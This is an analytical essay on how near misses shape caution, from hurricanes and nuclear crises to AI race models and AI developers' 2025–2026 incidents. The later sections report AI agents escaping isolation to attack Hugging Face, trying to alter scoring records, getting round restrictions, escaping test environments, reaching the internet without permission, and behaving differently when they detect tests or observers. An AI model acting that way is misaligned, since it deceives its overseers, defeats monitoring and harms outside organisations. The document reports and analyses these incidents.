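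Dillon's *Close encounters* calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". The labels describe how people see an event more than the event itself, because almost any near miss can be seen either way. People tend to see resilience when nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, but visible damage or information about the harm that nearly occurred makes them more cautious.

Dillon believes that a near miss changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, not how likely they think the event is. Someone can accept the forecast of a hurricane and still stay at home because the last one did no harm. If that is right, publishing better probabilities after a close call may not change what anyone does. A government or company would do better to explain what nearly happened.

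People also differ in how they tend to see near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency. Its developers tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept 10 of the questions. The scores helped predict how respondents would react to a near-miss disaster in a story. Two leaders could therefore agree on all the facts of a close call and still draw opposite lessons from it.

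Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina in 1996, where many people evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. That unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. But after Hurricane Dorian missed Florida in 2019, residents of flood-prone areas said they worried less about flooding than they had as the storm approached.

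Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern among American airlines, using data from 1990 to 2007. They defined a near miss as an outcome that could have been worse without "the intervention of good fortune", according to a notice from Georgetown McDonough School of Business. The airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious dangers, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This is probably the best evidence that the laboratory results apply to organisations, and airlines investigate near misses more thoroughly than most organisations do.

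The researchers' claims about disasters are weaker. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), a blog post about their 2011 article, quotes their finding that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. A study that starts from disasters will mostly find near misses that nobody acted on, because a company that corrected the fault after its first scare might have avoided the disaster.

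### When reassurance is a mistake

Taking comfort from a near miss is not always wrong, but a near miss can also be evidence that a system is fragile. Suppose an official thinks a warning system is equally likely to be sound or fragile. A sound system has a 10% chance of a serious false alarm in a given year, and operators catch 99% of these alarms. A fragile system has a 40% chance, and operators catch 80%. The chance of a false alarm that operators catch is therefore 9.9% in a sound system and 32% in a fragile one. After such an event, the official should raise the estimated chance that the system is fragile from 50% to about 76%.

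An official who thinks only about the catch, and forgets that the alarm itself was bad news, compares 99% with 80%. The official then lowers the estimated chance of fragility from 50% to 45%, and so feels slightly safer after an event that should have been frightening.

That second calculation would be correct if the quality of the system had no effect on how often alarms occurred. This condition holds for hurricanes. A weak roof does not attract storms, so a house's survival is a little evidence that it is strong. A false alarm or an agent's escape from its test environment is different because it comes from the system whose safety is in question.

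The experiments also did not include rivals, and most tested people one at a time. Dillon says researchers still need to find out what happens in a group when some members have had a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one. This matters even more between rivals, because if an event alarms one government and reassures the other, the alarmed government may offer restraint to a rival that sees no need for it.

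### Fear and a sense of control

None of the people in these experiments was in real danger. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that leaders of new nuclear powers become cautious only after fearing that nuclear war was about to begin, and that reading about the danger is not enough. He relies on psychological research in which frightened people accept less risk if they believe they have some control over what frightens them. The effect is weak if they feel helpless or completely in control.

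Khrushchev is Cohen's best case. By 1959 the Soviet Union could reliably threaten the United States with nuclear missiles, and Khrushchev tried to use that threat to get his way over Berlin. Cohen finds that he did not fear imminent nuclear war during the Berlin crises, and he went on making threats. After the Cuban missile crisis he said, "Of course I was scared," and he stopped challenging the West over Berlin and did not try to put missiles back in Cuba. The comparison is useful because it follows the same leader through crises in which he did and did not fear nuclear war.

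Mao Zedong had a similar scare in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the disputed Zhenbao Island, and Mao came to fear a nuclear strike in return. The Chinese leadership left Beijing, and China put its missile forces on their highest alert when a Soviet delegation flew in for talks that October. The two governments later agreed on measures to prevent further clashes, and China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

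The third leader Cohen discusses is Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001. In May 2002, after militants killed 30 civilians in Jammu, India threatened to invade, and Musharraf responded with missile tests and nuclear threats. By the end of the month he was hardly sleeping and feared a nuclear war. In the following years violence in Kashmir fell, and the two governments held secret talks to seek a settlement.

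Cohen argues that stronger defences do not explain the change, because they could not have stopped further attempts in Berlin, Cuba or the mountains of Kashmir. He also argues that having nuclear weapons cannot explain it, because these countries had them both before and after. The United States was pressing Pakistan to restrain the militants in the same months, and Cohen admits that it is difficult to separate the effect of this pressure from that of Musharraf's fear. He thinks fear explains more, because Pakistan made few real concessions to Washington and released many of the militants it had arrested.

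Cohen's evidence about what leaders felt is uneven. Khrushchev described his fear himself, but for Musharraf Cohen relies partly on how much Pakistani newspapers wrote about the crisis. His evidence about control is weaker. He infers that the three men felt some control over escalation because they dominated their own governments, but a leader can dominate a government and have no idea whether the enemy will attack. Mao's evacuation of Beijing suggests that he was preparing for an attack. Unless researchers can establish how much control a leader felt without looking at what he did next, they can explain restraint by a feeling of control and recklessness by the lack of one.

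A crisis can also make leaders angry. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, whose work Cohen cites, found in 2001 that fearful people make safer choices and angry people make riskier ones. A leader who feels both frightened and humiliated could become more cautious or take more risks, which may be why some of the losers in Leng's study took a harder line afterward.

It is also unclear how long fear lasts. Cohen expects a leader's successors will usually have shared the experience, but eventually they will not have. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Musharraf had been out of office for more than sixteen years.

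Cohen advises the United States not to threaten to overthrow Iran's government if Iran builds a bomb. He thinks leaders would be most likely to use nuclear weapons if they expected to lose power anyway, because they would feel little control. Fear makes people careful when they feel in control, and external pressure could remove that feeling.

### What leaders already believed

Leaders who stop making threats may still refuse to limit their weapons. In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, Bidgood (2024) found that the evidence does not support the common belief that frightening crises lead the superpowers to negotiate. Her earlier doctoral dissertation at King's College London examined how Cold War nuclear crises affected arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to IGCC's *Sarah Bidgood*.

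In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) describes how she used archives to compare what leaders believed before they took office with the policies they followed afterwards, including after crises. She found that some crises led to no arms control. Where arms control did follow, the leader had usually believed in it beforehand and learned little from the crisis. Kennedy supported arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave him a better opportunity to pursue it. A president who believed that stronger forces were the best protection against nuclear war could use the same opportunity to build more weapons.

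The political scientist John Kingdon described how such opportunities work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials and experts often have a proposal ready for years before anyone in power takes an interest. A crisis draws attention to the problem and may weaken the proposal's opponents, so its supporters have a short time to get it adopted. The limited test ban that Kennedy's disarmament agency had helped draft before the Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern.

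Belief alone is not enough either, since Kennedy already believed in a treaty in 1961 but did not get one that year. Bidgood's *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control* presents a theory of how crises and existing beliefs combine to bring leaders to negotiate. Reagan's record fits this theory fairly well, since he had approved a strategy that included negotiation even before Able Archer.

Bidgood uses evidence from before leaders took office, which avoids the mistake of inferring a president's belief in arms control from his signature on a treaty. The account explains Soviet decisions less well. Kennedy's beliefs can explain why he wanted a test ban, but it was Khrushchev who dropped his objection to a limited ban in 1963. Khrushchev's earlier beliefs cannot explain that change unless something else had altered his circumstances, such as the quarrel with China. Cuba is also the only crisis that Bidgood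 discusses in any detail in the interview, and arms control did follow it.

### Separating learning from opportunity

Cohen and Bidgood disagree less than they seem to, because Cohen explains why leaders stop provoking crises and Bidgood explains what they do about their weapons. After 1962, the Soviet Union never repeated a gamble like Cuba but kept building missiles, which is consistent with both accounts. Fear may be enough to keep a leader from repeating a mistake, while the beliefs he already held determine whether he seeks safety in a treaty or in a larger arsenal.

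Bidgood's explanation is more convincing for formal agreements. It accounts for the crises that produced no agreement, which are hard to explain with a theory of learning from fear, and it fits the long history of proposals that preceded the hotline and the test ban. Cohen's explanation is more useful for tacit restraint, where one frightened leader can simply stop doing something.

Private records from shortly before and after a close call would help show how much each explanation contributes. A leader who has learned something should begin to say new things in private, such as that his own forces might start a war by accident, while one who has only gained an opportunity will make his old arguments to a more receptive audience. Public speeches are much less useful, because both kinds of leader would have reason to say that the crisis had changed them.

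Researchers could also follow people who went through the same crisis with different beliefs. If they learned a common lesson from it, their views should move closer together. If the crisis only created an opportunity, they should keep disagreeing while one side gains influence.

The best comparison would be near misses that leaders knew about but the public did not. Leaders can learn from a secret scare, but it cannot rouse voters or put pressure on a legislature. If leaders regularly held back after such scares, learning would be the better explanation. If they acted only when the public was also frightened, the better explanation would be that public fear gave them a political opportunity. Records showing which Soviet leaders heard about Petrov's alarm in September 1983, and what they changed because of it, would therefore be more useful than another history of the Cuban missile crisis.

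## 2019–June 2026: expectations of an AI warning shot

Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that a limited disaster would frighten governments and companies into cooperating while they still could. Others doubted that such a disaster would come in time, or that anyone would learn the right lesson from it. For most of these years there were few serious AI incidents, so both sides argued from other technologies and from mathematical models of races.

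### Early hopes and doubts

Many early writers on AI safety expected no warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who thought that AI might go very quickly from seeming safe to causing a catastrophe. The assumption looks weaker now that AI's progress has turned out to be more gradual and its abilities uneven. A system with uneven abilities may try something dangerous and fail at it in public.

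In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), was guarded about this hope. He imagined AI systems that gain influence by being useful and occasionally fail badly. An automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People would broadly understand the danger but find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce, so they might not respond until they had "a clear warning shot". He added that developers who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one, so good engineering could remove the warnings without removing the danger.

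Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought that Covid-19 had already tested how governments would respond to a warning shot. In 2021 he had urged his allies to push for safer biological research, as practice for AI. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, reported that they had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments were still funding gain-of-function research on viruses, although a pandemic had just killed millions of people and the research had little commercial backing. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

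Commenters replied that governments had acted firmly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had acted on the Y2K computer bug and the security of Soviet nuclear weapons before any disaster happened. One defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these. A better objection is that nobody has established where Covid-19 came from, and if it came from an animal, it was not a warning about laboratories. President Trump did pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. His administration blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, and the change of government explains the timing better than any new evidence does. Soares was therefore too pessimistic about whether a restriction would come, but one that took five years would do little good in a fast-moving AI race.

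Holly Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event serves as a warning only to people who are ready to see it as one. The release of ChatGPT alarmed her at once because she had spent years working out what a talking computer would mean. A comment on her post quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was writing about Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved strangely in 2023. Some people saw its behavior as a sign of worse to come, and others saw a bug that Microsoft could easily fix. Dillon and Tinsley found the same division in their experiments on hurricanes and spacecraft.

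*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape, and that people responded with "a collective shrug". It concedes that some of the shrugging was reasonable, because the escape attempts happened in contrived tests and only a small fraction of the time. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* asks for stronger evidence, such as catching a model subverting security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape would explain. But a model capable of that might already have caused a catastrophe in another way.

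### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space's review of past disasters identifies five conditions that turn a warning shot into an international agreement: a trusted institution already exists to draft the agreement, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and workable solutions are ready. Chernobyl met all five, while the harm from Three Mile Island stayed within the United States.

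The review's most successful case is the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment programme had built a framework for negotiations, the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes to sell, and the Reagan administration came to favour a strong treaty. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the world has since phased out 98% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

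Covid-19 did far more harm but produced a weaker result. The World Health Organization already existed and the virus spread worldwide, but the United States and China quarrelled over the virus's origin, and rich countries secured most of the early vaccines. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025. It has no enforcement authority, and the United States stayed out.

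The cases in the review were chosen because they were well documented, are often cited in debates about AI, and differed in how much cooperation followed. Including failures was sensible, because a study of successes alone could not show what made them succeed. But the review has one more condition than it has main cases, so several other lists of conditions would fit the cases equally well. The conditions were also judged with the outcomes already known, and "aligned interests" are particularly easy to find after governments have signed an agreement.

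Some of the cases fit the conditions less neatly than the list suggests. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still analysing the measurements that confirmed CFCs as the cause of the Antarctic hole, so governments did not need fully clear evidence of the cause to act. The American and Soviet navies reached their 1972 agreement without a trusted international body to draft it. Such a body probably matters more when dozens of countries must agree than when two rivals can negotiate directly. The review presents the conditions as a rough guide rather than a way to predict outcomes.

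Its conclusion about AI is still plausible. Investigators may not be able to tell whether a developer, a user or the model's own behaviour caused a disaster, and no international body has the expertise and standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. The review therefore recommends using small incidents to build institutions and test solutions before a large one happens.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

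The economist David Tan raises a more basic objection in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If both sides would suffer equally from a disaster, the size of the disaster may not affect their decision to race.

The argument is easiest to see in a simplified version of his continuous-time model. Suppose that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has a chance p of working safely, whichever side deploys it. If it works, the winner gets V and the loser gets S. If it fails, both lose D. Winning is worth pV − (1 − p)D and losing is worth pS − (1 − p)D. The difference is p(V − S), whatever D is. With p = 0.9, V = 100 and S = 0, the figures are:

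| Cost of disaster (D) | Value of winning | Value of losing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −10 | 90 |
| 10,000 | −910 | −1,000 | 90 |

A warning shot that raises each side's estimate of D from 100 to 10,000 makes the expected payoff of winning negative, but each side still prefers winning to losing by exactly as much as before.

Tan's full model adds a prize whose value fluctuates, a chance of safety that rises with research time, and a cost of deployment. If that cost is 9 and the other numbers stay the same, a side prefers deploying first to coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 10. But it expects a profit only if the prize is worth more than about 21 when D is 100, or about 1,121 when D is 10,000. Tan calls the range between 10 and the profit threshold the "suicide region", where rational rivals deploy even though they expect to lose. The region widens as the damage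 from a disaster increases.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In his AI race, waiting gives no protection, because the rival deploys anyway.

### When restraint becomes stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds more room for restraint. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or a faster pace of development. One of them is certain to reach AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the other's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the extra danger.

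A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the gain is 30. If c is 20, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, neither benefits from speeding up while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable. A warning shot could bring about this change by raising both governments' estimates of c from 20 to 40.

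It would not guarantee restraint, because racing remains stable too. A country that expects its rival to speed up will incur c whatever it does, so going slowly would give up 30 without avoiding c. In that case c cancels out, just as D does in Tan's model. Each country needs a way to show the other that it is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much emphasis on verification.

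In a second version, the countries also earn money from AI while they work towards AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country that speeds up alone earns 2 more per round than it would if both went slowly. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, restraint is stable only if c exceeds 48, rather than 30. This may be the more important result for companies, because a better model brings in customers long before anyone reaches AGI.

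### What divides the models

Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival deploys by default. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose their pace at the start. If both sides can stop, each would much prefer no deployment to the expected loss of 910 in the table above. If one side cannot stop, or cannot convince the other that it has stopped, Tan's comparison between winning and losing is the relevant one.

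Both models assume that haste makes AGI more dangerous, but they differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model it does, provided that both countries hold back. In the simplified version of Tan's race, coming second does not make the winner's system any safer. Suppose instead that a rival under less pressure would spend longer on safety, raising the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.95. If D is 100, losing would then be worth −5, still far below the 80 from winning. But if D is 10,000, losing would be worth −500, which is better than the −910 from winning. This small change to the model reverses its result, because a sufficiently frightening warning shot would now persuade each side to let the other go first.

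Both models also spread the loss equally, which fits a global catastrophe better than the smaller incidents likely to come before one. After a near miss, one developer may lose customers and reputation while its rivals are unharmed. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash and slow down the country that had raced ahead. A developer that feared such a backlash would have a reason to be cautious, because its rivals would not suffer equal losses.

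RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents another model, in which rivals sabotage each other. Adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to that model could make cooperation possible. None of these models has been fitted to data that could settle the dispute. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits his model, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma between governments that think c is small.

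### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan's first remedy is a penalty that only the side deploying an unsafe system pays. He sets it at 2D because the two sides together lose 2D if the system fails. With D at 10,000, a penalty of 20,000 and a 10% chance of failure would lower the value of winning by 2,000, far more than the gap of 90. With D at 100, the penalty would lower it by only 20, and deployment would still go ahead, as it should, because the two sides together would expect to gain from it.

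No developer could pay a penalty of twice the cost of a global disaster, and after the worst disasters nobody would be left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance, in escrow or through catastrophe bonds. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his equations, developers pay the penalty only when the system fails, so the equations do not quite describe this arrangement, but even a partial deposit would weaken the incentive to hurry. A government could demand a deposit from its own companies, but it is much less clear who could demand one from the United States and China.

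Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the winner must give the loser 40 of its 100, the gap between winning and losing falls from 90 to 18, and an equal split removes it. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. In Tan's full model, with the deployment cost of 9, the loser's share has to be about 34% if D is 100 and almost 50% if D is 10,000, so the winner would have to promise more after a warning shot.

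The loser must also believe the promise, which brings back Fearon's commitment problem. A winner with the overwhelming power Tan imagines could keep everything, and a rival who foresaw this would go on racing. Inspections could calm the early stages of the race by showing each side that the other was far from finishing, but Tan thinks they could also set off a sprint at the end, when the side that was behind saw that it was about to lose.

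### Promises made without a near miss

Companies and governments made some commitments in these years without waiting for a close call. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

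This was a weak joint commitment to restraint. Each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its promises. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025. If any event prompted the promises, it was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed the public what AI could do but was not a near miss. The Option Space counts it as a warning shot of sorts and credits it with contributing to the creation of new government safety institutes and to the non-binding declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

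Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same. No AI system had come close to launching a nuclear weapon. Petrov's false alarm of 1983 is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it happened 41 years earlier and does not explain the timing. Both sides probably gave up little, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. They also remained free to use AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack, and neither could inspect the other's systems.

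In 2023 Anthropic made its best-known promise of restraint, pledging to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. A new version of its policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, though Anthropic sets its own limits and can revise them.

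Tan's model explains the decision fairly well. A company that pauses alone while its rivals carry on gives up its chance of the prize and does little to prevent a disaster. But there is no public record that the pledge ever forced Anthropic to pause, so its removal doesn't show how long the company could have sustained one.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Three months before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic had disclosed the most serious misuse of its models up to that time. On 13 November 2025 it said that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, but China denied this. The hackers had got Claude to help by presenting the work as a security firm's defensive tests. Anthropic estimated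 that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

The campaign was a plausible warning shot. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, and a more reliable model could let a small group attack far more organisations at once. The campaign was not quite a near miss, because some victims suffered real intrusions. It was also not a loss of control, since the hackers chose the targets and Claude did roughly what they wanted.

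People quickly disagreed about what it meant. Chris Murphy, a US senator, took it as proof that the country urgently needed to regulate AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. Gwern's remark about Sydney applies here too, although this time the harm was real.

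Anthropic made the most definite changes. It closed the hackers' accounts, warned the victims and the authorities, and improved its detection of such attacks. Rival developers made no new joint promise in response to the campaign. A US House committee held a hearing in December. That same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful AI chips to China and ordered federal officials to challenge state laws that regulate AI. The campaign did not prevent either decision, though neither was a response to it.

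This is what the review's conditions would lead one to expect. The harm crossed borders, but China denied responsibility, no established institution was ready to take up the case, and the two governments had little shared interest in pursuing it. This supports the theory only weakly, because most incidents lead to no agreement whatever the conditions. A comparison with 2015 is more informative. China made its pledge against commercial hacking that year because the United States was about to impose sanctions, and no comparable public threat followed the 2025 campaign.

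The disclosure may even have made the race more attractive. Defenders learned what to fear, but every intelligence service also learned that an AI model could do most of the work of a hacking team. In Tan's model, such news raises both V and D, and only V affects the gap between winning and losing.

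## July–December 2026: AI developers after their incidents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, which makes it a much clearer near miss than the espionage campaign of 2025. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work, and their leaders began to argue that the whole industry should slow down.

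### The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out while the company was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They published their findings on 26 August.

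*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion lasting several days. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Many wrongly assumed that the scoring system would inspect their records, and some tried to alter those records. Other agents declined to join in or challenged the rest. The investigators cautioned that they had relied on automated tools and might have overstated how well the agents coordinated. Simon, who works in Microsoft's security division, did not have the full transcripts and relied on published accounts.

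In a similar incident that began earlier, in May, OpenAI agents with permission only to read the internet made about 17,000 edits to a disused German programming wiki. They shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. The agents used more than 3,700 invented names, and nobody knows how many agents were behind them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes Claude escaping a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later partly blamed the company's incidents on its failure to filter out broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He added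 that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* attributes the hold to Astra's skill at hacking, and says OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The attack on Hugging Face probably contributed, because it had shown what agents with such skills could do outside a test.

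The extra tests were inconclusive. Astra could recognise a test about half the time, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The release began on 3 September, six days after the large training run restarted.

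Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were mostly repairs, since they addressed the kinds of fault that had led to its incidents.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, an internal model got past its safeguards during training and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by the 25th it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and their use of software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Pausing more than the one run suggests that OpenAI thought the fault might be general.

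On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The table sets these measures beside the ones Anthropic announced in November, which followed no incident.

| Preceding incident | Disclosed | Restraint | Scope | Length | Condition for ending | Status in December 2026 |
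|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | July and August | OpenAI paused some training | Training for release; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Tighter security and more tests, as judged by OpenAI | Ended |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Selected tests and training environments | Several weeks for the training | Unclear | Unclear |
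| OpenAI model's unauthorised internet access | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use | Its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | Unclear; OpenAI now refers to it in the past tense |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its limits in tests | 28 September | OpenAI shelved the public release | One model | Open-ended | Unclear | Unclear |
| None | 26 October and 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | First stage of training; smaller research continues | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | In force until at least January |
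| None | 30 November | Anthropic barred new models from research on their successors | Models that advance the frontier; safety work exempt | 14 days for each model | Automatic | In force as an experiment |
| None | 30 November | Anthropic held back general release | New frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse | In force |

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November, says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". It does not quantify the cost or say when the pause ended.

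### Amodei's first essay and his rivals' replies

Until September the two companies had acted separately. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face.

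Amodei treated the attack as a disaster that almost happened, the reading that made people more careful in Tinsley and Dillon's experiments. He conceded that the attack was easy to dismiss because it did so little damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast may prove wrong, but he wanted every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

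He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers would have had no use for the extra time. He wrote that trying to learn about dangerous agents from that period's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to stop training altogether.

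His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access similar to its own staff's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step but made no commitment to the other two.

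The evaluators were to have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's existing risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

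Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said evaluators were a great idea and promised to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed to the public.

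Much as Osgood had recommended, Anthropic began by announcing a small, safe concession without waiting for anyone else, and its main rival matched it. But letting evaluators in does not slow research, and none of the three rivals promised to slow theirs. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) quotes a security executive, Pankit Desai, who did not believe the companies would stop developing models, given commercial pressure and the fear that China would go ahead.

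Musk's distinction between research and release has supporters. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes treating AI companies like drug companies, which may experiment freely but must prove that a product is safe before selling it. This would help against criminals who misuse released models. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the September incident, since one happened during a test and the other during training, when the proposal would still let companies experiment freely.

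### The White House accord

On 29 September, the rivals made their first joint commitment since the attack on Hugging Face. At a meeting with President Trump, he and executives from Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a document that Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the controls worked. The accord also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

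The summer's incidents influenced the promise about unintended hacking. But none of these promises limits how fast a company may develop its models, and no court can enforce them. The accord also declares each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. This is close to the opposite of the jointly agreed limits that Amodei had asked for.

Trump had rejected the idea of a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, so he was unlikely to sponsor one. He and the companies could all sign the accord, however.

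### The statements of 30 November

In a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January. According to Business Standard, he said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

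UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from work on model capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

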